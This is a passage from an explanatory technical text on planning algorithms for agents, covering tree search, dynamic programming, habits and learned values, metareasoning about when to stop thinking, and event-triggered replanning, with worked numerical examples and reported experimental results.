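Here ḡ is the average expected free energy along the branch, nⱼ is how many times the planner has followed the branch, and n is how many times it has visited the point where the branch starts. The square root is larger for branches followed less often, and C sets the weight of the square root in the score. Suppose the planner has followed branch A eight times, with an average expected free energy of 1.0, and branch B twice, with an average of 1.5. With C = 1, A scores −0.46 and B scores −0.43, so the planner tries B next, even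 though B's average is worse so far.

Champion and colleagues built *Branching Time Active Inference* on this procedure. Each node in its tree holds a predicted belief about the state. The tree branches only on actions, so the method compares plans rather than policies, and the agent responds to observations by replanning. Their main test was the task in which exhaustive planning had run out of memory. Of the seven actions, five lead straight to unpleasant states, and the other two begin paths that look equally good until the shorter one turns out to be a trap. In the hardest version, the trap becomes visible only after eight steps.

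| Version | Exhaustive planning | Branching Time Active Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 seconds | 0.1 seconds, 10 iterations |
| Medium | 20 minutes | 0.2 seconds, 10 iterations |
| Hard | Ran out of memory | 0.8 seconds, 20 iterations |

The planner took the right path in all 100 runs of each version. Twenty iterations add only 140 situations to the tree, compared with the exhaustive program's 5.8 million plans. The running times are not quite comparable, because the exhaustive program ran in Matlab and the new one in C++, but a faster language would not have solved the memory problem. The task also suits tree search unusually well, since five of the seven actions immediately look bad.

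With too few iterations, the planner did no better than chance. In the hard version, it took the right path in 50% of runs with 10 iterations and 49% with 15. Its search had not yet reached the trap, so both paths still looked the same.

Champion and colleagues found an equally sharp threshold in a maze where the agent observed its distance from the exit, ignoring walls, and no first move brought it closer. With 10 or 15 iterations per decision, the agent stayed at the start in every run, and with 20 it always got out. Planning more for each decision also saved time overall. A successful run took 0.2 seconds, while a failed run with 15 iterations took 1.0 because the agent had to keep planning as long as it stayed in the maze. When the researchers also specified which squares the agent should prefer, 15 iterations were enough.

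A planner that uses tree search loses a record of the alternatives as well as certainty. Exhaustive planning evaluates every path, so the agent can later work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Champion and colleagues point out that after a tree search, the agent would have to simulate most of those alternatives from scratch.

### Sampling what might happen

Branching Time Active Inference keeps its search tree smaller by not branching on observations. Other planners branch only on sampled observations. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, stores a set of sampled states at each point in the tree instead of a complete belief.

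Champion and colleagues compared the two planners on a frozen lake, where an agent had to reach a frisbee without stepping into holes. On the first lake, their planner always reached the frisbee with 20 iterations, taking about 0.26 seconds per decision. POMCP reached it in 52% of runs with 100 iterations. With 1,000 iterations, it succeeded in 97% of runs and took 1.35 seconds per decision. It did no better with 2,000 iterations, succeeding in 93% of runs.

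On the second lake, Branching Time Active Inference needed 50 iterations to reach the frisbee. POMCP did not reach it, but the two planners collected nearly the same reward because the agent earned some for being near the frisbee. Which planner collected slightly more depended on the length of the episode. The agent could observe its own position throughout, so the comparison reveals little about how the planners would perform if an important fact were hidden.

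Maisto and colleagues point out that POMCP has to try every possible observation at a belief at least once, and that in the worst case its selection rule takes a very long time to find the best branch. A later planner, DESPOT, builds its tree from a limited sample of observations. If a planner of this kind fixes 100 samples of how chance events might turn out, each eight-step plan can lead to at most 100 different sequences of observations, so the tree has at most 6.6 million leaves instead of 430 million. But an event with a probability of 1% will be missing from 100 independent samples 37% of the time, and the agent will then plan as if the event could not happen.

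Averages can also mislead a planner. Suppose one branch splits in two at each of ten steps, and one of its 1,024 endings gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. Random rollouts through this branch earn about 0.001 on average. A second branch that always gives 0.1 will look about a hundred times better, even though an agent that chose correctly at every step of the first branch would earn 1.

Maisto and colleagues designed *Active Inference Tree Search* partly for deceptive trees like this. It uses expected free energy to choose where to expand the tree, without random rollouts. They report that it solved deceptive trees and problems that require exploration, and matched the best existing solutions on RockSample, a standard large problem in which an agent must find out which rocks are worth collecting. The method still examines only part of the tree, so its success depends on whether the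 expected free energy found so far leads it to good branches.

### Calculating each result once

*Dynamic programming*, which includes backward induction, lets paths that reach the same state share their scores. Paul and colleagues applied it to expected free energy. Their agent works backwards from the horizon, but instead of assuming that it will always take the best action in a state, it uses the softmax function to predict what it would do there. When the agent can see the state, the score of an action is:

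G(s, a) = g(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ P(a′ | s′) G(s′, a′)

This is the recursion of sophisticated inference with states in place of beliefs, so the agent can store the scores in a table.

For a grid of 100 states with four actions and a horizon of 30 steps, the formulas that Paul and colleagues give for the three methods lead to these counts:

| Method | Formula | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | states × actions × steps | 12,000 |
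| Scoring every fixed plan | states × actions^steps | 10²⁰ |
| Full sophisticated inference | (states × actions)^steps | 10⁷⁸ |

Each of the 12,000 scores is an average over the states that might follow, so the agent may need about a million multiplications, which is still very little work for a modern computer.

Paul and colleagues tested the agent in grids of up to 900 states. It started from random places, had to learn how its actions moved it, and planned 80 steps ahead with a preference only for the goal. It did about as well as Dyna-Q, a reinforcement learning program that also trains on simulated steps, and better when the goal moved every ten episodes. Dyna-Q had to update its stored values each time the goal moved, whereas the active inference agent could replace its preference and plan again. But in the first few episodes, the active inference agent took longer to reach the goal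 than an agent moving at random, because it was still exploring.

The method assumes that the best action depends only on the current state or observation, which was not true in the T-maze. In some of the tests, Paul and colleagues added 25% noise to the agent's movements and to its readings of its position. But these tests did not require the agent to plan a detour to find out where it was.

### Adjusting all the steps together

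A planner can also start with a rough estimate of the whole future and improve it, without listing alternatives. Nuijten and colleagues used this approach when they tested the epistemic priors. For each future step, their planner keeps one table of how likely each action is in each state, and other tables for the states and observations that might follow. It calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the variational free energy, adjusts all the tables slightly to lower it, and repeats this thousands of times. The agent then takes the most probable first action and replans.

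The saving comes from keeping a separate table for each step. In the T-maze, which has five places and four actions, a single table covering four steps contains 180,256 numbers. By the same count, a single table for five steps would contain 3.4 million. Separate tables would contain 962 numbers in total for four steps and 1,202 for five, so their size grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Nuijten and colleagues tried the separate tables in a maze like the one described earlier, where the cue drops the agent at a random place. Over 200 episodes, their agent reached the correct goal every time. Sophisticated inference reached it in 94% of episodes, and an agent that scored fixed plans reached it in 61%. In the task with a key and a locked door, their agent looked 20 steps ahead. The standard programs for the other two methods could not run that task because they need a complete list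 of its states and observations.

Separate tables lose the connections between distant steps. In this planner, a later action can depend on where the agent will be, but not on what it will have learned from the cue. The agent reads the cue because the epistemic priors reward information, and uses what it learned only when it replans. Improving a plan by small changes can also stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. Nuijten and colleagues report reliable convergence in all three of their environments, with 1,000 to 5,000 rounds of adjustment per decision.

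Another way to solve such problems is *message passing*, in which the planner updates its belief about each future step using short summaries of the steps before and after it. One pass through the future therefore takes time proportional to the horizon, but the planner may need many passes before the beliefs agree. Branching Time Active Inference uses message passing to compute the beliefs at each new point in its tree.

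### Planning in longer steps

Da Costa and colleagues suggest that animals plan far ahead by using models with several levels. For example, a person planning a journey chooses between the train and the car before thinking about which foot to move first.

An agent that chooses among four actions at each of 12 steps has 16.8 million fixed plans to compare. If it first plans three long steps, each towards one of four intermediate goals, it compares 64 plans. It then compares 256 plans for the four short steps towards the first of those goals, for a total of 320 before it can move.

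The agent gives up any route that does not pass through an intermediate goal, even if it is the shortest. It also needs to know at the upper level which goals it can reach and how easily. If a door on the way to the first intermediate goal is locked, all 64 long plans may have the wrong score. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* avoided part of this problem because its researchers supplied the pictures of intermediate goals.

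An agent can take longer steps simply by repeating an action. Champion and colleagues used a task in which an agent slides a shape around an image with 32 possible positions in each direction. They made planning manageable by having the agent carry out every chosen action eight times, so it could cross the image with 4 decisions instead of 31. With four actions to choose from at each decision, this reduces the number of possible plans from about 5 × 10¹⁸ to 256, but the agent can no longer stop partway through the eight repetitions.

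### Habits that guide the search

An agent that has planned in the same situation many times can learn to produce the answer directly. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe habits in active inference as a form of *amortised inference*, which makes later decisions faster by reusing earlier computation. Running a habit takes one pass through a network, however far ahead the original planner looked.

Fountas, Sajid and colleagues, in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, combined a habit with tree search. They trained a neural network to predict, from the current state, which action the agent would choose after searching. The network can select an action on its own, but it also guides the next search. When the planner reaches a state for the first time, it draws an action from the habit. In states that it has visited before, it favours actions with a high value of:

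U(s, a) = −G(s, a) + c Q(a | s) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

Q(a | s) is the probability that the habit gives to action a in state s, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried that action there, and c sets the weight of the habit. With c = 1, a habit probability of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the value of an untried action but only 0.1 after six tries. By then the simulated results matter more. But if the habit gives an action almost no probability, the planner is unlikely to try it even once. The habit then learns from searches that left the action out, so if the low probability was a mistake, it can persist.

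The search can also end before its maximum number of iterations. Fountas and colleagues stop it when the most visited action's share of the visits exceeds an equal share by more than a threshold. With four actions, an equal share is 25%, so with a threshold of 0.5 the search stops when one action has more than 75% of the visits. The agent still needs some iterations to find out whether one action stands out.

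How much this saved is unclear. In the task of sorting shapes by moving them to the correct corner, the agent performed best with a threshold of about 0.8. With four actions, an action's share can exceed an equal share by at most 0.75, so under the published rule the search would never have stopped early. In a three-dimensional environment with food and obstacles, the agent performed best with a threshold of about 0.1 and 16 iterations. It did better there than DQN and A2C and about as well as PPO, all standard reinforcement learning methods that do not plan. Fountas and colleagues used the default settings for all three methods and caution that this was not a thorough benchmark.

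Champion and colleagues later ran the agent with the habit network on the shape-sorting task and compared it with their own agent, Branching Time Active Inference. The agent with the habit network achieved 84% of the possible score, and Branching Time Active Inference achieved 97%. But the agent with the habit network had to learn from images how the shapes move, which took about two days of training on a graphics processor, while Branching Time Active Inference was given the rules of movement, the type of shape and its approximate position. The result shows how well tree search works with a correct model and a small table of states, but not which planner is better.

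### Learned values in place of deeper search

Unlike a habit, which recommends an action, a learned value estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards. A planner can stop its simulation early and use this estimate instead of simulating the remaining steps. In the tree with four actions and three observations, looking three steps ahead and then using learned values means examining 1,728 leaves instead of the 430 million at eight steps.

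Learned values can also correct the mistake caused by pruning at the stream. If the rat has learned that the far side is worth −6 and the bank −1, it needs to simulate only one step to find that wading scores −3 in total and staying scores −1. But if another animal has eaten the fruit, the rat will keep wading into the cold water, relying on the old value, until it learns a new one.

Paul and colleagues tried a similar idea in active inference, by letting the agent learn its preferences for places on the way to the goal. After each move from observation o to o′, the agent updates the desirability c of the place it left:

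c(o) ← (1 − η) c(o) + η eʳ c(o′)

Here r is the reward for the move and η is the learning rate. If r is −0.1 for each move and the goal has a desirability of 1, the desirability of a square next to the goal approaches 0.90 and that of the square before it approaches 0.82. The agent can then follow the rising values by planning one step ahead. In the grids, it improved over time but did worse than the agent that planned 80 steps ahead by dynamic programming.

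MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, combines a habit, learned values and tree search. Its world model learns to predict only what the search uses: the reward, the value of the situation and the action that a search would probably choose. It does not have to predict what the agent will see. The agent searches before each move, then trains its networks on the results, so that later searches start with better suggestions and values. It ran 800 simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi, and 50 in Atari games.

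Dreamer, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, plans during training rather than when choosing an action. It learns a world model from experience and uses it to imagine short sequences of events, 15 steps long in the original version. It trains a policy to do well in these sequences, using a learned value function to estimate the rewards after the last step. To act, it updates its estimate of the current state and runs the policy once.

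### How much does searching before each action add?

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues removed or changed parts of MuZero to find out where its planning helped. They tested the agent on control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board. Planning helped most during learning, because it gave the policy better examples to learn from and led the agent to more useful experience. Shallow searches did as well as more complex ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone was not enough for the agent to generalise well to new situations.

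That result comes from an agent whose policy has already learned from thousands of searches, so another search often picks the action the policy would have chosen anyway. A policy that has not learned from a planner has more room to improve, which may be why planning still raised the success of the robot policy that Alrasheed and colleagues tested in 2026.

Learning can also improve the search itself, as it did for the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that needed only 9 rollouts per decision. The later section "When better plans in the model fail in the world" covers whether such plans also work outside the model.

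The table compares the methods, where possible on the eight-step tree with four actions and three observations, which has 430 million leaves when fully expanded.

| Method | Computation per decision | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning to two actions per belief | 1.7 million leaves | The best plan starts badly |
| Branch and bound | Depends on how tight the limits are | Loose limits save almost nothing |
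| Monte Carlo tree search | As many iterations as the designer allows | The important difference lies beyond the searched part |
| 100 sampled courses of chance | At most 6.6 million leaves | A rare but important event is missing from the sample |
| Dynamic programming over states | States × actions × steps | The best action depends on what the agent has learned |
| Gradient planning with separate tables | Proportional to the horizon, repeated thousands of times | Small changes can't reach the best plan, or later actions must depend on earlier observations |
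| Planning in longer steps | 320 plans instead of 16.8 million, for 12 steps without observations | The best route avoids the intermediate goals |
| Three steps, then learned values | 1,728 leaves, plus earlier training | The values are wrong or out of date |
| Habit, or a policy trained in imagination | One pass through a network, plus earlier training | The situation is new or the goal has changed |

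## Time pressure and the value of further thought

None of these methods specifies how long the agent should plan. A tree search can stop after 20 iterations or after 2,000, and an agent with a habit can skip the search. *Metareasoning* means deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. How long to plan depends on how much time and computation further thinking would take and how likely it is to change the agent's choice.

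### Three kinds of time pressure

Under a deadline, an agent can think without penalty until time runs out, after which further thought is useless. If the robot must choose a turn within ten seconds and a rollout takes one second, it can run ten rollouts and only has to choose which ones, though that choice can still decide the outcome. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes an agent that could travel by train or by taxi. Planning the train journey will take another eight minutes, and planning the taxi journey will take four or eight, with equal probability. If the agent divides its time equally, both plans progress at half speed and neither is ready in time. An agent can also meet a deadline by starting to move before its plan is complete. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) reports that a planner able to do this outperformed one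 that had to finish planning first, whenever time was tight.

When every unit of thought uses resources, such as battery charge, time, or the tokens a language model writes before it answers, an agent needs a way to decide when to stop thinking. No outside event stops it, so it has to judge whether the next rollout will help enough to justify the resources it uses.

An agent's situation can change while it thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone that must either spend energy to hold its position while it plans or let gravity pull it down. A Mars rover that plans for too long as a sandstorm approaches may be damaged, even if the plan it produces is excellent.

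Whether a planner is fast enough depends on how soon the agent must act. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* needed 16 seconds to plan a movement. That delay does little harm when the arm is reaching for a cup standing on a table, but it is far too long if the cup is falling.

### What one simulation is worth

In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built their theory around the *value of computation*, which is how much further computation is expected to improve the decision, minus what is lost by spending time on it. I. J. Good had already proposed in 1968 that a chess program could use this value to control its search, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations*.

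Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 14 or 4 with equal probability. One simulation would reveal B's value. B is worth 9 on average, so without the simulation the agent takes A and gets 10. With the simulation, it takes B if B is worth 14 and A otherwise, so it expects 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. The simulation therefore improves the decision by 2. If running it reduces the payoff by 0.5, its value of computation is 1.5 and the agent should run it. If running it reduces the payoff by 3, the value is −1 and the agent should take A immediately.

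Under a deadline, the same simulation is worth 2 if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't. The agent might also lose an option if the world changes while it thinks. If A disappears during the simulation with probability p, leaving only B, thinking first has an expected value of 12 − 3p. This is better than taking A at once only if p is below two thirds.

Looking at the cue in the maze gives the agent a new observation, whereas a simulation only calculates what already follows from the agent's world model. The agent doesn't know B's value until it has done this calculation.

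### Deliberation as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues treat the agent's deliberation as a decision problem of its own, the *metalevel decision process*. It has four parts:

- The state is what the agent currently believes about the value of its options.
- The actions are the computations it could perform, plus one that ends deliberation.
- Each computation changes the belief, and the agent can predict how probable each change is.
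- Each computation has a cost, and stopping earns the expected value of the option that looks best at that point.

The agent's best policy for this problem follows from another Bellman equation:

V(b) = max { maxₐ U(a | b), max_c [ −cost(c) + E V(b′) ] }

Here b is the current belief, U(a | b) is the expected value of option a under that belief, c is a computation, and b′ is the belief after it. The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of computing and then continuing in the best way. In the example, with a cost of 0.5, stopping is worth 10 and simulating is worth −0.5 + 12 = 11.5.

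Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about B improves the decision by 2, so if each simulation costs 0.5, the agent should run no more than four on average, however little each one reveals.

Many tree searches choose their next branch with the UCT rule, which comes from the study of a different problem, in which a gambler plays several slot machines and keeps every payout. A planning agent keeps only the result of the action it finally takes, so a rollout that goes badly is no worse for the agent than one that goes well. Hay and colleagues conclude that searches using rules of this kind try actions that currently look poor too rarely, and that the rules don't specify when to stop. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*,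 replaced UCT only for the first action of each rollout. In most of their tests, the search then chose better actions with the same number of rollouts.

### Where looking one computation ahead fails

Solving the whole metalevel process is usually impractical, so many planners use Russell and Wefald's shortcut of evaluating each computation as if it were the last one before acting. In the example, this gives the right answer because a single simulation is enough to decide which action to take.

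Now suppose each simulation only raises or lowers the estimate of B by 0.5, with equal probability, until the estimate reaches 14 or 4. It starts at 9, so after one simulation it will be 9.5 or 8.5. A is better in both cases, so one simulation cannot change the choice. An agent that looks one computation ahead assigns the simulation no value and takes A.

Two simulations could at best raise B's estimate to equal A's. Three have a one in eight chance of raising it to 10.5, an average gain of 0.06. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the gain, three subtract 0.03 and are worth running. As the table shows, an agent can do much better by running more simulations.

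| Cost per simulation | Best policy | Average number of simulations | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Continue until the estimate reaches 14 or 4 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | Take B at 13, take A at 7 | 32 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | Take A immediately | 0 | 0 |

The one-step rule takes A immediately in all three cases. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy computes whenever the rule does, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also found that stopping is right if the rule would stop at every belief the agent could still reach. That condition fails here, because if the estimate of B reached 10, one more simulation would improve the decision by 0.25.

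The best policy can look wasteful afterwards. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, about one decision in ten takes more than 200 simulations, so its total cost exceeds 2, the value of perfect information. Each simulation was still worth running at the time, because the agent could not recover the cost of the earlier ones.

Tolpin and Shimony explain that the one-step rule does especially badly in tree search because a single rollout barely changes an average. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after nine rollouts each, one action averages 0.8 and another 0.5. A tenth rollout with a reward of 1 would raise the weaker action's average only to 0.55, and one with a reward of 0 would lower the stronger action's average only to 0.72. No single rollout can change the choice, although twenty might. Tolpin and Shimony therefore used a rough estimate of each rollout's value to choose what to simulate,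 but considered it too crude for deciding when to stop.

### When information is worth having

Agents that minimise expected free energy already calculate information gain, so it would be convenient if they could also use it to decide whether to keep thinking. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that, for one kind of task, the expected one-step improvement from a computation exactly equals its information gain. In these tasks, the agent's final output is a set of probabilities, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

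Choosing an action is normally a different task, because the loss depends on what the agent gives up by choosing wrongly. In the first example, the simulation provides 0.69 nats of information and improves the decision by 2. If B's two possible values were 12 and 6, the simulation would provide the same amount of information but improve the decision by only 1. If they were 9.5 and 8.5, it would still provide that much information but would not improve the decision.

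Tuisov proves that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, even when the information concerns the best decision itself. Suppose an agent has to guess two hidden facts. The first is as uncertain as a fair coin, and a wrong guess brings a loss of 0.01. The second has a 10% chance of being different from what the agent expects, and a wrong guess brings a loss of 1. Revealing the first fact provides 0.69 nats of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005, while revealing the second provides 0.33 nats and reduces it by 0.1. An agent that seeks the most information picks the first computation, which is worth a twentieth as much as the second. Lowering the loss from a wrong guess about the first fact shrinks that fraction further.

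Low information gain is a better guide than high information gain. Tuisov proves an upper limit on what a single computation can contribute before its cost:

one-step improvement ≤ L √( I / 2 )

I is the information gain in nats and L is the largest possible loss from a wrong decision. In the example with small steps, the first simulation provides about 0.005 nats. The worst mistake, choosing B over A when B is worth 4, loses 6, so the simulation can improve the decision by at most 0.30. If running it reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, the agent could reject it as a final step without calculating anything else. But the limit covers only one computation at a time. A hundred of these simulations improve the decision by 2 on average, so an agent that stopped whenever the next one would provide little information would make the same mistake as the one-step rule.

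These results apply only when a computation affects the outcome through the final decision and the resources the computation uses. Tuisov excludes worlds that change while the agent thinks, where even a very informative simulation may describe a situation that no longer exists.

### Deciding how to think also takes thought

An agent that calculates the value of every possible computation spends time on those calculations. Horvitz and Breese (1990) pointed out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources an agent commits to metareasoning are no longer available for carrying out a solution. The agent could try to work out how much metareasoning is worthwhile, but that would be a third level of reasoning that also uses resources, and so on without end.

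In Lin's model, the agent can at any moment either take the action its current policy recommends or pause and think while the world carries on. Finding the best way to alternate between the two is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. However, the only general method known to work may have to run the planner to the end to find out how its answers would improve, and by then the agent has done all the thinking it was trying to avoid. Conitzer and Sandholm add in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even simple decisions about how to use thinking time, such as how to divide it among several separate problems or which of several actions to examine, are hard in the worst case.

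In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning would probably often do worse than none, because an agent with a good planner would reach the same decision without it and use less computation. A little metareasoning can still be better than either. Lin stops the regress by having the agent assume it will think for only one more step. The agent repeats this calculation at every step, so it can think for longer than it assumed, but it may stop too early for the reasons given above.

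Another approach is to learn in advance when further thought is worthwhile. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) use the fact that the improvement from computing lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate. The lower is the improvement if the agent stops after the next computation, and the upper is the improvement from perfect information. In the example with small steps, these are 0 and 2. Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of such quantities minus a multiple of its cost. It learns the weights from practice decisions, so the agent only has to evaluate the formula when it faces a real one.

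The learned formula performed almost as well as the best possible policy in problems small enough for Callaway and colleagues to solve exactly. When the agent chose among two to five options, its average reward after subtracting the penalty for computation was 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the best policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule. An agent that always ran as many simulations as allowed averaged 0.20. In planning problems with up to six steps, the learned formula earned 0.39 per step and the one-step rule 0.31, while the agent that always simulated the maximum lost 1.74 per step because the penalty for its computations exceeded the reward they added.

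Callaway and colleagues then deducted the time spent on metareasoning from the agent's available time. In their scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds, but the team deducted 3.6 seconds to be safe. The deductions eliminated at most one simulation, and the decisions were still better than when the manager divided the simulations evenly among the cities.

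Learning moves most of the computation that metareasoning requires to a time when nothing is urgent, but doesn't eliminate it. Callaway and colleagues note that this is worthwhile when the agent faces the same kind of decision many times and each simulation takes a lot of computation. Their method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations will change its beliefs, which is a demanding kind of self-model.

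### An agent that learned when to plan

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, July 2026) applied the same idea to agents that must repeatedly choose between a habit and a planner. The habit, which the paper calls a reactive policy, consists of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner. Labiosa and Hanna trained it on only half of the tasks in each environment, so that it would be good at those and unreliable at the rest. The planner uses a world model to search for a sequence of actions. It can make a short, medium or long plan, covering 15%, 30% or 50% of the task's time horizon.

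Every action takes one unit of time, and every step of a plan takes another half unit to compute. Ten habitual actions therefore take 10 units, while ten planned actions take 15. Once the agent has made a plan, it carries out the whole sequence without stopping to check.

Another network, the *meta-policy*, chooses between the habit and the three kinds of plan. It learned by reinforcement learning to reach the goal in as little time as possible. Its inputs are the uncertainty of the habit's four networks, the distance to the goal and its last choice, along with the same information from its three previous decisions. None of these inputs requires search, so the agent can decide whether to plan without planning first.

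Labiosa and Hanna tested the method in five environments. In *Box Push*, the agent pushes three boxes onto targets, and a box pushed into the wrong corner can get stuck permanently. In *DoorKey*, it fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In *Fetch*, a robot arm with seven joints reaches around obstacles. In *Maze*, the agent finds its way through a grid, and in *Navigation*, through continuous space. The table gives the average return over 30 training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 300 episodes. The return is minus the total time spent planning and acting, so numbers closer to zero are better.

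| Environment | Meta-policy | Habit only | Short plans only | Medium plans only | Long plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 |

The meta-policy beat every fixed strategy in every environment. It took 59% less time than the best fixed strategy in Fetch and 46% less in Box Push, but only 8% less in DoorKey and 4% less in Navigation. No single fixed plan length worked best in every environment. Short plans did worst in Box Push, where a search of five steps is too shallow to find a solution and a careless push can make the task impossible.

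The meta-policy usually settled on the habit and one or two plan lengths. In Box Push and Maze, it divided its choices roughly evenly between the habit and long plans, which is consistent with the habit having learned half of the tasks. It chose the habit 77% of the time in Fetch, but only 20% of the time in Navigation.

To find out which inputs mattered, Labiosa and Hanna removed them one at a time and trained the meta-policy again.

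| Input removed | Average return, five environments | Return in Box Push |
|---|---|---|
| None | −24.1 | −24.3 |
| Distance to goal | −25.7 | −20.9 |
| Previous choice | −27.0 | −36.3 |
| Habit's uncertainty | −36.8 | −73.9 |
| Earlier observations | −43.5 | −110.7 |

Earlier observations and the habit's uncertainty mattered most, but much of the difference comes from Box Push. Averaged over the other four environments, the return was −24.1 with all the inputs, −26.8 without earlier observations and −27.6 without the uncertainty. In those environments, the meta-policy could probably often detect a failing habit from the fact that the agent had stopped getting closer to the goal. In Box Push, the meta-policy did slightly better without the distance to the goal as an input.

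All the alternatives to the learned meta-policy used the same method at every decision, so the results don't show whether a simple hand-written rule, such as planning whenever the four networks disagree strongly, would have done as well.

### Planning less often or less deeply

When Labiosa and Hanna raised the cost of planning, the meta-policy planned less often, even in some situations where the habit was poor. But the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed roughly the same. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the meta-policy learned when to plan but not how long to plan.

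Two features of the experiment may have contributed to this. Most environments had one or two useful plan lengths, and a plan shorter than these could not solve the task. The effort counted against a plan also rose in proportion to its length, whereas the computation in a real search can grow much faster with depth. A steeper increase would have given the meta-policy a stronger incentive to shorten long plans.

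People seem to plan less deeply under time pressure. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) gave two groups of 15 people either 2 seconds or 700 milliseconds for each choice in a three-step task. The hurried group relied less on simulating all the way to the outcome, and more on simulating one step and using learned values for the rest. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had 30 people play a version of four-in-a-row with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The players' estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed, but they did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more on the board.

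Unpredictability affected the meta-policy's choice of plan length differently from cost. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little noise to the effects of actions, the meta-policy chose the habit about 70% of the time, up from about 45%, and long plans about 5% of the time, down from about 20%. Errors build up over a long plan, while the habit responds to the current situation at every step.

The need to plan can also disappear with practice. In three of the environments, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the habit on the agent's plans. The meta-policy called the planner where the habit was uncertain, so the plans supplied examples that the habit lacked. As the habit's uncertainty fell, the meta-policy planned less, and by the end of training it used only the habit.

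All these results come from a planner with a perfect world model. With a learned model, the planner could also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, which is where the meta-policy relies on it most. The world did not change while the agent planned, so the experiment penalized thinking but did not test it in a changing world. The agent also could not abandon a plan halfway, for example when its observations no longer matched its predictions.

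## Prediction error as the signal to plan again

The agent that Labiosa and Hanna trained carried out each plan to the end, even if something went wrong on the way. An agent that replans after every step avoids this problem, but it runs a full search each time, which often just confirms the plan it already had. *Event-triggered replanning* is a compromise. The agent stores the events it predicted when it made the plan, compares them with what it observes after each action, and plans again only if the two differ too much.

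At the junction, where one turn in ten fails, the robot would replan only after a failed turn instead of after every turn. It can detect the failure without new rollouts by comparing the result with the prediction from its original plan.

### Looking back and looking ahead

A *prediction error* is the difference between what the agent predicted and what it then observed. The agent can measure this error only after acting, but it can calculate its uncertainty beforehand. Either can be large while the other is small. A robot that is 99% sure the left arm is clear has little uncertainty, but makes a large error if it runs into a box. A robot on a freshly waxed floor may be very uncertain about a turn that then goes as predicted.

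Expected free energy also concerns the future, but the agent would have to score the alternatives again to find out whether another plan is now better, and a trigger is meant to avoid that computation. A prediction error takes much less computation but gives less information. It shows that the old plan rests on a wrong prediction, without showing whether a new search would find a better one, so it is only a rough proxy for the value of computation.

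### Three rules for replanning

*AdaReP*, published in June 2026, compares three ways to replan less often. With a fixed schedule, the agent replans every m steps. With a fixed threshold, it replans when the prediction error exceeds a set value. The third method, also called AdaReP, uses a threshold that changes from step to step. With either threshold, the agent also replans when it reaches the end of its plan.

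With a fixed schedule, errors can grow between replans. If each step doubles any deviation from the plan, the deviation is 32 times as large after five steps. The paper's upper limit on the resulting loss can therefore grow exponentially with m. A fixed threshold limits the deviation, but the same deviation may be harmless at one moment and serious at another. In tests on simulated manipulation tasks, no single schedule or threshold worked best for every task and world model.

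AdaReP calculates its threshold as follows:

ε = ε₀ × exp(−α d) × exp(−β L)

Here d is the prediction error, the distance between the observed and predicted states. L is the *local sensitivity*, an estimate of how strongly small changes in action affect the state. The agent calculates it by dividing the distance the state just moved by the size of the command it sent. ε₀ is the base threshold, and α and β set how strongly error and sensitivity lower it.

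Suppose ε₀ is 1, α is 1, β is 0.5 and the sensitivity stays at 1.

1. The agent observes an error of 0.3. The threshold is exp(−0.3) × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.45. The error is smaller, so the agent keeps its plan.
2. At the next step the error is 0.6. The threshold falls to exp(−0.6) × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.33. The error is now larger, so the agent replans.

In this simple version, when the sensitivity is 1, the error equals the threshold at about 0.40, so the rule makes the same decisions as a fixed threshold of 0.40. If the sensitivity rises to 3, the two are equal at about 0.19, so an error of 0.3, which left the plan in place at a sensitivity of 1, triggers a new plan.

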